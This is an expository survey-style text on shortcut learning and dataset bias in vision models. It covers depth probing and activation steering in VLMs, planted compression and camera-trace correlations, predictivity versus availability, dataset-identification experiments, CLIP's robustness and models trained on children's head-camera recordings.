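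When the nearer shape was higher in the frame, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 42.8% of the questions correctly. The readout from its activations was right for 99.0% of the same scenes, so the model's mistakes did not come from failing to encode the depth order.

It is less certain what the probe detected. The rendered scenes contain fog and a light at the camera, both of which change an object's appearance with distance, so the probe may have learned that paler shapes are farther away. That cue would still have given the model the right answer, but the near-perfect score would then depend partly on how the scenes were rendered. The results on photographs are more convincing on this point. For pairs with misleading height, the readout was right 82.6% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 75.0% correctly, so the gap was also much smaller than in the rendered scenes.

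Zou and Marttinen next probed the activations at the last position of the input, from which the model produces its answer. They used one probe to identify the nearer object and another to identify the letter of the correct option. In rendered scenes, the object probe did little better than guessing, while the letter probe reached 91.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The first probe's failure doesn't show that the information was missing. The correct letter and the order of the options together determine which object is nearer, but the order was random, so "A" meant the first object in some questions and the second in others. A linear probe generally can't combine the letter and the order to identify the nearer object.

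### Strengthening the readout

To find out whether the encoded depth order could affect the answer, Zou and Marttinen changed the activations directly. The probe's weights define a direction, v, along which the activations of nearer and farther objects differ. At one layer, they measured which object the activations placed nearer, then shifted the two objects' patches in opposite directions:

Object read as nearer: new activations = old activations + αmv

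Object read as farther: new activations = old activations − αmv

Here m is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and α sets how strong the change is. The rest of the network then processed the altered activations as usual. The method never uses the true depth of the test picture, so a wrong readout pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Zou and Marttinen chose the layer and strength using pictures separate from the test set.

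In rendered scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4% when height was misleading, and from 50.2% to 90.8% when size was misleading. Zou and Marttinen did the same with eight more of their 11 VLMs, and the table shows accuracy before and after for six of them.

| Model | Rendered: height misleading | Photographs: height misleading | Photographs: both cues right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 71% | 75% → 81% | 89% → 88% |
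| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45% → 84% | 69% → 78% | 89% → 86% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7% → 47% | 47% → 62% | 86% → 85% |
| InternVL3-38B | 24% → 32% | 63% → 63% | 88% → 88% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34% → 38% | 40% → 38% | 85% → 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 47% → 57% | 53% → 47% | 87% → 78% |

Several comparisons suggest that the direction itself mattered for Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding random directions of the same size gave 41.5% accuracy on rendered scenes with misleading height, about the same as with no change. Reversing the direction had the opposite effect on the answers. Adding the direction at the answer position instead of at the objects gave only 47.6%. Telling the model to ignore size and height lowered accuracy to 36.0%, and giving the model an estimated depth map as an extra input raised accuracy to 51.8%.

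These results are good evidence that the encoded depth order can influence Qwen3-VL-8B's answer, but weaker evidence that it normally does. In rendered scenes, α was 1.0, so the added vector was as long as an average activation vector. A change that large may affect the answer even if the model ordinarily makes little use of the direction. Without the added vector, the model's preference between the two options varied only weakly with the readout in these scenes. In photographs, the preference followed the readout fairly closely even without the added vector. The model may use the encoded depth order more in photographs, or the preference and the readout may depend on the same cues.

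The method is more useful as an experiment than as a way to improve a model. Its gains on photographs were small. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 80.6%, or eight more correct answers out of 144. On CV-Bench, a separate benchmark that includes depth questions, the method lowered the model's accuracy from 95.7% to 93.5%.

Results from Gemma-4 and InternVL3-38B show that an accurate readout may have little to do with the model's answer. For photographs with misleading height, the readout from Gemma-4-12B was right 83% of the time, but the model's answers were right only 39.6% of the time. Strengthening the readout did not improve accuracy, which was then 38.2%. When both cues were right, strengthening the readout caused new errors, mostly in pictures where the readout had been correct. In those pictures, pushing the activations towards the right answer led the model to the wrong one,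 perhaps because the change disrupted something else.

In InternVL3-38B, the same kind of change altered no answers on photographs with misleading size. Either model might use depth information at another layer or in a form the linear probe did not capture, so Zou and Marttinen don't treat these failures as evidence that the information is absent.

### Evidence for "encoded" and "used"

A claim about a model's activations needs a different kind of evidence depending on how strong it is.

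| Claim | Evidence that supports it | How the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model encodes the cue | A probe finds it in new images after controls for position, object category and related cues | The probe uses a property that nobody controlled for, or works out the answer itself |
| The model does not encode the cue | Several types of probe fail at many layers | The information is in activations that nobody probed, or in a form that the probes can't read |
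| A feature represents the cue | The feature changes when only that cue changes in the image | The edit changes something else as well |
| The encoded cue can affect the answer | Changing the activations along the cue's direction changes the answer, and random directions do not | The change is too large to occur in normal use |
| The model uses the cue | Removing the cue, from the image or the activations, changes the answer | The removal damages other information |

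When removing information from a model has no effect, the result is also hard to interpret. The model may have other copies of the information, as in Wang and Lu's experiments, or it may switch to another cue that gives the same answer.

The evidence on Qwen3-VL-8B lacks a removal test on ordinary photographs. Such a test would set the difference between the two objects along the depth direction to zero at every layer and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. If this reduced accuracy more than the same change along random directions, it would be good evidence that the model normally uses the information. Photographs in which size and height are uninformative would suit this test best, because the model could not use either cue to compensate.

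## Planting a correlation in the training data

Probes and edited images can show which cues a trained model encodes or uses, but not why it learned them. To test whether the training images are responsible, researchers can plant a correlation. They link a cue to the label at a chosen strength, train new models on the altered training images, and check whether a stronger link makes the models rely more on the cue.

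### Why released models are not enough

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 released encoders for traces of how a photograph was taken and processed. People can rarely see these traces. For example, JPEG compression shrinks a file by discarding fine detail, but at ordinary settings the picture looks the same.

The researchers trained linear probes on the encoders' activations. With image-text encoders such as CLIP, the probes correctly identified more than 80% of the time which of six compression levels a picture had, compared with 17% for guessing. To test for camera traces, the researchers masked the central 95% of each photograph to remove most of the information about its subject, and made sure that no photographer's pictures were in both the training and test sets. Probes on every image-text encoder still identified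 the camera's maker, out of nine, more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

The traces also affected results. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject in the collection. One encoder's score fell from nearly perfect to below 85% when the wrong candidates were taken with the same type of camera as the given photograph.

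Image-text encoders were the most sensitive, and self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 were the least. One possible reason is that self-supervised training usually distorts images' colours and geometry heavily, which may destroy the traces. But the two groups were also trained on different images with different objectives. Ramos and colleagues say they cannot pinpoint the cause, because retraining such models is expensive and many developers keep their data and methods private.

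### The procedure

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a simple version using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The experimenters pasted the same patch into different fractions of the dog pictures and trained a small network from scratch for each fraction. As the fraction rose, the networks got worse at recognising ships with the patch and dogs without it.

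In that design, a higher fraction also means more patches overall. A cleaner procedure keeps the number of patches constant and changes only which pictures have them:

1. Choose a cue that can go on any picture, such as a patch, a texture or a compression setting, and assign one version of it to each category.
2. Make several copies of the training set. In each copy, give every picture its category's version with a fixed probability, and otherwise pick a version at random. One copy should have a probability of zero, so that it contains the cue without the link.
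3. Train the same architecture on every copy for the same length of time. Repeat each run from several random starts to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. Test each model with the link kept, with the cue removed, and with the link reversed so that the cue points to the wrong category.

Park and colleagues ran all three tests after overlaying artificial textures on CIFAR-10 images. The table shows average accuracy for classifiers trained on the activations of fixed networks and on raw pixels. With ten categories, a texture that matches the category 10% of the time carries no information about the category.

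| Texture matched the category in training | Link kept | Texture removed | Texture misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 66% | 57% |
| 25% | 72% | 66% | 55% |
| 50% | 84% | 66% | 51% |
| 75% | 91% | 63% | 45% |
| 100% | 100% | 36% | 11% |

When the test images keep the link between texture and class, the classifiers seem to improve steadily as that link gets stronger in the training data. When the texture is removed from the test images, accuracy changes little until the training link is nearly perfect, because up to that point the classifiers have also learned to recognise the objects. Tests with misleading textures show the growing dependence on texture much sooner.

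A model trained with a predictive cue can also perform normally when the cue is removed but poorly when the cue is misleading. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) trained models to rate image quality with an added cue, such as an arbitrary A/B identifier, that predicted people's ratings. Without the identifier, a model performed as well as a control model trained with random identifiers. When the link between identifiers and ratings was reversed, it performed worse than the control.

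### Measuring how strong a link is

Cramér's V measures how strongly two sets of categories go together, from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible. It compares the number of pictures in each combination with the number expected if the two were unrelated:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

V = √(χ² / (n × k))

Here n is the number of pictures, and k is one less than the number of categories in whichever set has fewer.

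For example, suppose 80 of 100 cow pictures have light compression and 20 have heavy compression, while the counts are reversed for 100 cat pictures. With no association, each of the four combinations would have 50 pictures. Each count differs from 50 by 30, so χ² is 4 × 30² / 50 = 72, and V is √(72 / 200) = 0.6. An experimenter would get the same counts by giving 60% of the pictures in each category that category's compression level and choosing the level at random for the rest.

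Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, measured the natural link between an image's category and its compression settings. The strength of the link, V, was 0.047 in ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Released models trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to compression and camera traces than those trained on the 1,000 classes. This is consistent with the link causing the sensitivity, but the models also differed in their number of training images and classes, and slightly in their training methods.

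V tends to be too high when there are few pictures per class, so both values may be inflated. If they are uncorrected, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.03 for the smaller collection and 0.04 for the larger. A correction would lower both values, but ImageNet-21k's would still be higher.

### Twenty-two compression settings

To test the cause directly, Stojnić and colleagues combined 11 levels of JPEG quality with two ways of storing colour to get 22 settings. They randomly assigned one setting to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then recompressed every picture, using its class's setting with a fixed probability and a random setting otherwise. In this design, V nearly equals the fixed probability.

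The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the data. When compression was not linked to the classes, a probe could barely predict how heavily a picture was compressed. As the link grew stronger, the probe's accuracy rose noticeably. Probes for resizing, camera maker and aperture (the size of the lens opening) also improved, although the researchers had not linked any of these to the classes.

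Weak links did not noticeably reduce accuracy in naming objects on ordinary test pictures, but strong links reduced it considerably. Accuracy rose, however, on test pictures with the same link as the training set. Someone who tested only on pictures from the same source as the training set would therefore have chosen the model that depended most on compression.

To measure the effect on answers, Stojnić and colleagues use a distraction measure based on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by finding stored pictures with similar activations. If the test picture is a heavily compressed cow, they compare two arrangements:

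- The stored cows are heavily compressed and all other animals lightly compressed.
- The stored cows are lightly compressed and all other animals heavily compressed.

The measure of distraction is the difference in accuracy between the two arrangements. If the classifier gets 80% right in the first and 74% in the second, distraction is 6 points. An encoder whose activations don't depend on compression would score 0. For cameras, the measure is the difference between the two retrieval scores in the paired-photograph test.

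Distraction also increased with the strength of the planted link. Two vision transformers gave similar results, as did an experiment that linked the classes to 13 amounts of resizing. Because the pictures and architecture stayed the same across each series, the results are strong evidence that a link in the training data can make a model sensitive to such traces.

The spread to cameras is harder to explain. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use faint pixel patterns in general. But cameras differ in how they compress and sharpen photographs, so a model that encodes compression better may identify the camera from compression alone. Testing the models on photographs saved without compression and then processed identically would help separate these explanations.

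The researchers also tried linking some classes completely and leaving the rest random. This seemed to have a stronger effect than linking a share of the pictures in every class, but some of the extra effect may come from a stronger overall association. Linking 20% of classes completely gives a V of about 0.45, while linking 20% of the pictures in every class gives 0.2.

### Captioned web images

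Camera settings differ naturally between subjects. In Re-LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. About 40 million of its images still carry a record of the camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues grouped the captions into 6,238 topics and drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each:

- For the baseline, they chose images at random, which gave a V of 0.255 between topic and camera settings.
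- For the stronger link, they kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. V rose to 0.396.
- For the weaker link, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166.

They then trained image-text models on each subset in the same way as CLIP. Camera type consistently interfered more with recognition in models trained with the stronger link, and tended to interfere less in those trained with the weaker link. The stronger link did not reliably change how well a probe could read the camera settings.

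This experiment is more realistic than the one with compression because nobody altered the pictures, but it is less controlled because changing V meant choosing different pictures. For example, models trained on the weaker subset were the best at recognising objects, possibly because it had a more useful mix of pictures within each topic. To control for this, an experimenter could compare subsets that have the same number of pictures from each topic and from each camera, and differ only in how topics and cameras are paired.

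### Two remedies

Stojnić and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce the sensitivity that a ResNet-50 learns from the original ImageNet. The first was to randomly change the colours of training pictures, blur them or turn them grey. The second was to add a linear layer to the trained model and alternate between two training steps. They first trained a classifier to recognise the compression setting from the layer's output. They then trained the layer to make the classifier fail, while keeping the activations close to the original ones and pushing apart pictures with the same setting.

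| Remedy | Probe for compression | Probe for camera maker | Distraction by compression | Distraction by camera | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Altered training pictures | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The added layer learned only from compression settings, yet it also reduced distraction by the camera. Neither remedy removed the traces completely, since all the probe scores remain above chance. This model also lost a little accuracy, although the added layer maintained or slightly improved the accuracy of several released encoders.

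### Why training can favour the less reliable cue

A planted correlation sets how often a cue indicates the right label, but that alone does not determine how much a model will use the cue. Hermann and colleagues distinguish this property, predictivity, from availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use the cue. Availability depends partly on amplitude, or how strongly the cue changes the numbers the model receives. A background that fills most of a picture has a larger amplitude than a small animal in front of it.

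A small linear model shows how amplitude can matter. Suppose the model has to tell cows (label +1) from cats (label −1) using two cues. The presence or absence of grass points to the right animal 90% of the time and has an amplitude of 2. The outline is right 95% of the time and has an amplitude of 1. Each cue gives the model a number x, which is +a if the cue points to a cow and −a if it points to a cat, where a is the amplitude. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

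Output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at zero. Training reduces half the average squared difference between the label and the output. With a step size η, the first step changes each weight to:

w = η × average of (label × x)

The product inside the brackets is +a when the cue is right and −a when it is wrong. If the cue is right with probability ρ, the average is aρ − a(1 − ρ), so:

w = ηa(2ρ − 1)

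To get the cue's contribution to the output, we multiply the weight by the amplitude again:

Contribution = ηa²(2ρ − 1)

The amplitude counts twice, once in learning the weight and once in using it. With a step size of 0.1, the contributions after one step are:

Grass: 0.1 × 2² × 0.8 = 0.32

Outline: 0.1 × 1² × 0.9 = 0.09

Given an image of a cow on a beach, this model adds 0.09 for the outline and subtracts 0.32 for the missing grass, so it outputs "cat" even though grass is the less reliable cue.

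Further training changes this. If the cues make their mistakes independently within each category, the contributions develop as follows:

| Training step | Grass | Outline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 23 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| End of training | 0.32 | 0.67 |

Grass contributes more at first, but the outline's contribution exceeds it from step 23 and ends up about twice as large. By the end, the amplitudes no longer matter, because a small weight on a large number has the same effect as a large weight on a small one.

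Hermann and colleagues likewise found that trained linear models were relatively unbiased, while networks with even one non-linear layer favoured the more available cue, and deeper networks were more biased. They measured this bias against the best possible classifier, which also gives some weight to a less reliable cue. When the difference in amplitude between the cues was large enough, networks preferred a less reliable cue to one that was right 90% of the time.

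The effect also appeared in pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-18 on them. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even if it was less reliable than the square's. On the Waterbirds pictures, networks used the background more than its reliability justified. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background or turning it grey made them rely more on the bird.

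These changes to the pictures are important because availability has no agreed general measure. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity. If researchers call a cue "available" only because a model prefers it, they can't use availability to explain that preference. They can test the idea, at least in part, by predicting what will happen when they change the size of the bird.

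Hermann and colleagues also argue theoretically that non-linear networks favour available cues, but their proof assumes that examples of the same category vary very little. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, consider this assumption risky for real images. When they allowed more variation, even a linear network learned a shortcut shared by most of the training examples faster and gave it more influence at the end of training. This does not contradict the cow example, because their shortcut was stronger because it was more common, whereas grass had a larger amplitude. The best fit to the training data also requires some extra weight on a common cue.

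### Reliability early in training

Since models can learn an available cue early, its reliability in the first part of training might determine how much they use it later. Park and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by training networks in two stages. They varied how often the texture matched the category in the first stage, then made texture a strong predictor of the category in the second.

The table shows the share of answers that followed the object and the share that followed the texture when the two conflicted, averaged over two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

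| Texture matched in the first stage | Before the second stage: object / texture | After one epoch of it | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% / 7% | 5% / 83% | 0% / 100% |
| 25% | 24% / 29% | 2% / 94% | 0% / 100% |
| 50% | 15% / 56% | 1% / 98% | 0% / 100% |
| 75% | 9% / 75% | 0% / 99% | 0% / 100% |

The first stage clearly affected what the networks learned, but one epoch of the second stage removed most of the difference between them. How reliable a cue was early in training therefore did not determine how much the networks relied on it later. However, the first stage may have had little chance to leave a lasting effect, because even the best networks recognised only 31% of the objects before the second stage began.

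On textured digits, the early training had a more lasting effect. After one epoch of the second stage, a small attention-based network followed the digit in 95% of conflicts if the texture had matched the digit 25% of the time in the first stage, and in 48% if it had always matched. A small convolutional network fell from 63% to 3%. This suggests that unreliable texture early in training can delay a shortcut, at least when the network has already learned to recognise the object well.

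Degrading the first-stage pictures did not stop the CIFAR-10 networks from relying on texture when texture still predicted the category perfectly. Before the second stage, these networks followed the texture in 98% of conflicts. All of these experiments ended with training that rewarded the use of texture. Testing whether an early shortcut survives later training without one would require running the stages in the opposite order.

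### From planted cues to real ones

A planted cue usually varies less than a real one. An artificial texture looks much the same in every picture, while grass can be long, dry, blurred or hidden behind the cow. Real cues also occur together, as grass does with fences and daylight in a pasture. A model may therefore learn to associate a planted texture with a label faster than it would learn to associate a real cue with a label from ordinary photographs.

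*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared methods for reducing models' reliance on shortcuts at several correlation strengths. On artificial digits, most methods helped little at strengths up to 85% and more clearly at 95%. On chest X-rays, the gains varied more from one strength to another.

Planted links are also often much stronger than natural ones. A V of 0.8 is far above the 0.047 that Stojnić and colleagues measured in ImageNet, so we can't judge how much the natural link matters from the effect of the strong ones. The most relevant comparison is between the original ImageNet and the version with random compression settings. The model trained on the original encoded compression better, which suggests that the weak natural link had some effect. But random recompression also partly overwrites the traces already in the pictures, which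 could make those traces less useful even without the link.

These experiments also differ from released image-text models in scale. Most use small networks or mid-sized ones such as ResNet-50, and the web subsets contain millions of images, while released models may learn from billions. A larger model might recognise objects well enough to rely less on the shortcut. Large CLIP models suggest this, since they lose less accuracy on CounterAnimal's unusual backgrounds. But a larger model might also be better at detecting faint traces. Training models of several sizes on data with the same planted correlation, at a strength measured in real data, would show whether its effect grows or shrinks with model size.

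## What web photographs and everyday recordings teach

Ordinary training images contain correlations that no experimenter put there, largely because people choose what to photograph, what to post and what to keep in a collection. Everyday recordings involve far fewer of these choices. Comparing models trained on web photographs with models trained on everyday recordings could therefore show which cues result from these choices, but in most comparisons the training sets also differ in size and variety.

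### How selection enters web images

Web photographs usually show a mug in the centre of the picture, while a mug in a kitchen may stand at any angle, half hidden behind a plate. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) reports that almost all the mugs in a Google Images search for "mug" had their handles on the right. Torralba and Efros call such habits of photography capture bias. They use the term selection bias for a collection's tendency to contain particular kinds of image, such as street scenes or the results of a keyword search.

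Web collections can also lack the pictures that would expose a shortcut. Nearly every photograph of a boat shows water, so a classifier needs pictures of water without boats to learn that water alone doesn't indicate a boat. Torralba and Efros call this problem negative set bias. They trained car detectors on six collections, then replaced the car-free test pictures with a mixture from all six. Average precision fell by 16–20% for three of the collections, which suggests that the detectors mistook unfamiliar things for cars. The ImageNet detector did not get worse, perhaps because ImageNet's own car-free pictures were more varied.

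Stojnić and colleagues found that the subject of a photograph is also correlated with the camera settings. In the pictures that Zou and Marttinen used, height in the frame is correlated with distance.

### Guessing the dataset

Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to tell which of 12 collections a picture came from, using 1,000 pictures from each. It named the right collection for 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for guessing. If every collection were a fair sample of the same visual world, the classifier would have done no better than guessing.

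Differences in subject matter explain part of this, because some collections contain mostly scenes and others mostly single objects. But when the classifier saw only cars cut out of the pictures in five collections, it still named the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid parts of the cars in LabelMe.

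Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment with three much larger collections in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*. YFCC contains photographs from Flickr, while CC and DataComp contain captioned images from across the web. A modern convolutional network trained on a million images from each correctly identified which collection an image came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

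All the test images were new, so the network had not simply memorised its training images. As a control, Liu and He divided YFCC at random into three collections, and accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%. The later test had fewer possible answers, a stronger model and far more training images, so the rise from 39% to 84.7% doesn't mean that collections have become more distinctive.

### What gives a dataset away

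Zeng, Yin and Liu (*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, 2024) transformed the images in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version to find out which properties distinguish the three collections. Their training was shorter than Liu and He's, so their score for unaltered images is slightly lower.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
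| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% |
| Object outlines | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth maps | 73.1% |
| Coarse detail only, in grey | 70.4% |
| Maps of object and surface categories | 69.8% |
| One-sentence descriptions | 63.8% |
| New images generated from those descriptions | 58.1% |
| Randomly shuffled pixels | 52.2% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Many properties help identify which collection a picture came from, and they overlap. An outline, a depth map or a description can each reveal that a picture shows a street, so their scores can't be added together. Average colour helps mainly because YFCC's pictures are darker. Shuffling patches of 16 by 16 pixels hardly reduced accuracy, so local detail is almost enough to identify a collection.

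The images generated from descriptions provide the best evidence that content matters. A vision-language model described each original image, and a single generator then made a new image from each description, for all the collections. This should remove traces of the original camera and file, but the classifier still did much better than chance.

The differences in content fit how the collections were built. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and more kinds of object per picture, as one might expect from personal photographs on Flickr. DataComp has the fewest kinds of object per picture and many products on plain backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is partly because its builders kept images that resembled ImageNet pictures. If so, ImageNet's bias toward a single central subject has carried over to a much larger collection.

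An object classifier trained on these collections may ignore such differences. To show that DataComp's white backgrounds affect recognition, someone would have to train object classifiers on different collections and test them on images with changed backgrounds.

### Traces of resizing

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the success at guessing which dataset an image came from is due to image size. Networks usually need all images to be the same size, and resizing can leave a trace of the original size. Enlarging a small thumbnail makes it smooth, while shrinking a large photograph leaves it sharp.

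Researchers trained three networks to identify whether an image came from YFCC, CC or DataComp, then gave them artificial textures that contained no objects. When the textures were originally 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were originally 640 pixels wide, a common size in CC, the networks assigned 49–57% of them to CC.

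Shrinking every image to 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224 lowered accuracy on the real collections from 84–87% to 68–72%. The shrinking probably removed some of the size traces, but it also removed fine detail that shows what is in the picture. Liu and He shrank their images further, to 64 pixels, and still reached 78.4% accuracy. They used 100 times as many training images, which may have helped their network learn differences in content as well.

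To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted DINOv2's activations into three groups without using the collections' names. They then matched the groups to the collections in the way that gave the highest score, 47%. They conclude that the collections differ much less in content than earlier work suggested.

That score probably underestimates the difference, because sorting finds the strongest divisions among the images, and these may not be the ones that separate the collections. Zeng and colleagues' classifier scored 58% on the newly generated images, which had no trace of the originals' size. Resizing therefore seems to explain part of the 84.7%, but the collections also differ considerably in what they show.

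### Words and logos

Web images also often contain words. The participants in Liu and He's study mentioned text, advertisements and stickers as signs that a picture came from DataComp, and logos and explanatory text as signs of CC. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that "logo" and "design" were prominent in descriptions of both collections.

Captions can make the words printed on objects in photographs useful to a model. Suppose a shop posts a picture of a mug printed with "Best Dad" and captions it "Best Dad mug". Recognising the printed words then helps CLIP match the picture with its caption during training, perhaps more than recognising the mug does. The words would not help in this way if the model were trained to choose between "mug" and "plate".

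Filtering can increase the share of images that contain text. DataComp's builders used CLIP to keep images that matched their captions well, and Zeng and colleagues point out that this favours images containing text. A model trained on the filtered collection therefore gets a larger share of examples in which reading helps, partly because CLIP had learned to match words.

A model is often right to read the text in an image, for instance when a sign identifies a shop. Reading becomes a shortcut when the words name something that isn't there. Overlaid text can also mislead a model that can't read, because the model can learn the text as a visual pattern, as happened with the copyright tag in the horse pictures.

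An experimenter can tell these two kinds of reliance apart by changing only the word and keeping the text's typeface, size and position the same. If a model answers "cat" when "cat" is printed on a photo of a dog, but not when "cap" is, the model is using the word's identity. The experimenter could also train two models on the same images, but remove any words visible in the images from one model's captions. If captions are responsible for the reliance on words, the model trained on the edited captions should be harder to mislead with printed words.

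### Images, captions or training objective

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in its training images, captions and objective, so comparing the two can't show which difference makes CLIP more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied these factors separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

Their measure is effective robustness:

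Effective robustness = accuracy on the unusual images − accuracy expected from the ImageNet score

The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to models trained on ImageNet. For example, suppose models that get 75% on ImageNet typically get 63% on the unusual images. A new model that gets 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the unusual images then has an effective robustness of 6 points. The correction is needed because models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on other images too.

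The unusual images came from several test sets, including collections of sketches and artistic renditions, as well as ObjectNet, which shows household objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. A model that relies on typical backgrounds or standard views should do badly on ObjectNet.

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of captions by recovering the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. The title, description or tags named the object for 94% of them. The team trained one model to match these pictures with their text, as CLIP does, and another to classify the same pictures using ImageNet's labels. Both models had the same type of image encoder and roughly the same effective robustness, which was far below the original CLIP's. Starting the first model with CLIP's trained text encoder improved its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

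The team then changed the training images. They trained an encoder on 15 million pictures from YFCC, without their captions, by having it match altered versions of the same picture. To turn it into a classifier, they trained it further on the 11% of these pictures whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name.

| Training on YFCC | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on unusual images |
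|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images only, then class names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models performed similarly, and both had higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet. Other experiments made the remaining explanations less likely. Training on ImageNet with objectives like CLIP's, but without text, gave little or no effective robustness. The wording of CLIP's test prompts did not explain CLIP's effective robustness either. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

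This is strong evidence that the choice of images matters more than the captions or the objective, at least at these fairly low accuracies. Fang and colleagues also attribute the gain to more diverse images. But the datasets were also selected differently. ImageNet's builders searched for pictures of particular categories, while YFCC took what people uploaded to Flickr, so the experiment can't show whether diversity or selection matters. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

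Another possible explanation is that web collections contain images like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing training images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's images are. Models trained on the remaining images did not lose significant performance and were still far more robust than models trained on ImageNet with similar accuracy.

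Close matches to the test images therefore can't explain CLIP's robustness on their own. But the removal could have left in some sketches that looked different enough from those in the test. A model could still learn from these to recognise objects without their usual colour and texture. Removing all drawings would test this more directly.

None of these results shows which cues produce the extra robustness. A model could do better on ObjectNet by relying less on backgrounds, by recognising more viewpoints, or both. Finding out would require running the tests from earlier sections on pairs of models like Fang and colleagues', which share a training method and differ only in their training images.

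### Recordings from children's heads

Torralba and Efros note that people also learn to see in a limited environment, yet cope well with new ones. The SAYCam recordings give a sense of such an environment. Three children wore head-mounted cameras for one to two hours a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months.

Even these recordings can contain overlaid text. Some have a time stamp at the bottom, which *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) cropped out. Otherwise, a model could have used the stamp to tell, for example, which frames came from the same day.

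*Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) trained models on the recordings, without labels, to generate the images piece by piece. It then tested how useful the models' activations were for recognising objects and scenes. The models did much better than an untrained model and reached a substantial fraction of the performance of a model trained on ImageNet. Results differed little between the three children.

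The models' activations tended to depend more on the background and low-level surface features, and less on the main object. Models trained on small parts of ImageNet also represented objects less distinctly, so the off-centre and partly hidden objects common in everyday recordings are probably not the full explanation. The study suggests that a model needs training images that show objects against many different backgrounds before it learns to separate the two.

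That explanation is plausible, and it would fit the problem of boats and water. A child may see the same cup hundreds of times, but nearly always in the same kitchen. However, the evidence about backgrounds comes from a qualitative analysis of models trained on one child's recordings. It doesn't measure the models' shape bias or how much accuracy they would lose on a new background. Tests with cue-conflict images and background swaps could measure both, if the models recognise the original objects well enough.

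### Quantity, variety and selection

SAYCam's roughly 500 hours of video, at 25 or 30 frames per second, contain about 51 million frames, more than 40 times the number of pictures in ImageNet's usual training set. But the frames are much less varied than ImageNet's pictures, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and the same rooms and toys appear for months.

*Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) tried to control for the quantity of training data by comparing models trained on 194 hours of video from one child's perspective with models trained on about as many hours from Kinetics-700, a collection of short clips of human actions. This is a better comparison than one with ImageNet because both sets of models learn from similar amounts of video.

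The comparison still can't show whether a difference between the models comes from how people chose and filmed the videos or from the number of places and objects in them. Kinetics clips average about 9 seconds, so 194 hours would contain roughly 78,000 of them, while the child's recordings cover about two years of one life.

The table shows what changes in several of the comparisons. For a random part of a collection, "Same" means that the same people and filters selected the images.

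| Comparison | Quantity | Variety | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions or class labels on the same ImageNet pictures | Same | Same | Same |
| A random part of ImageNet or all of it | Different | Different | Same |
| ImageNet or YFCC | Different | Different | Different |
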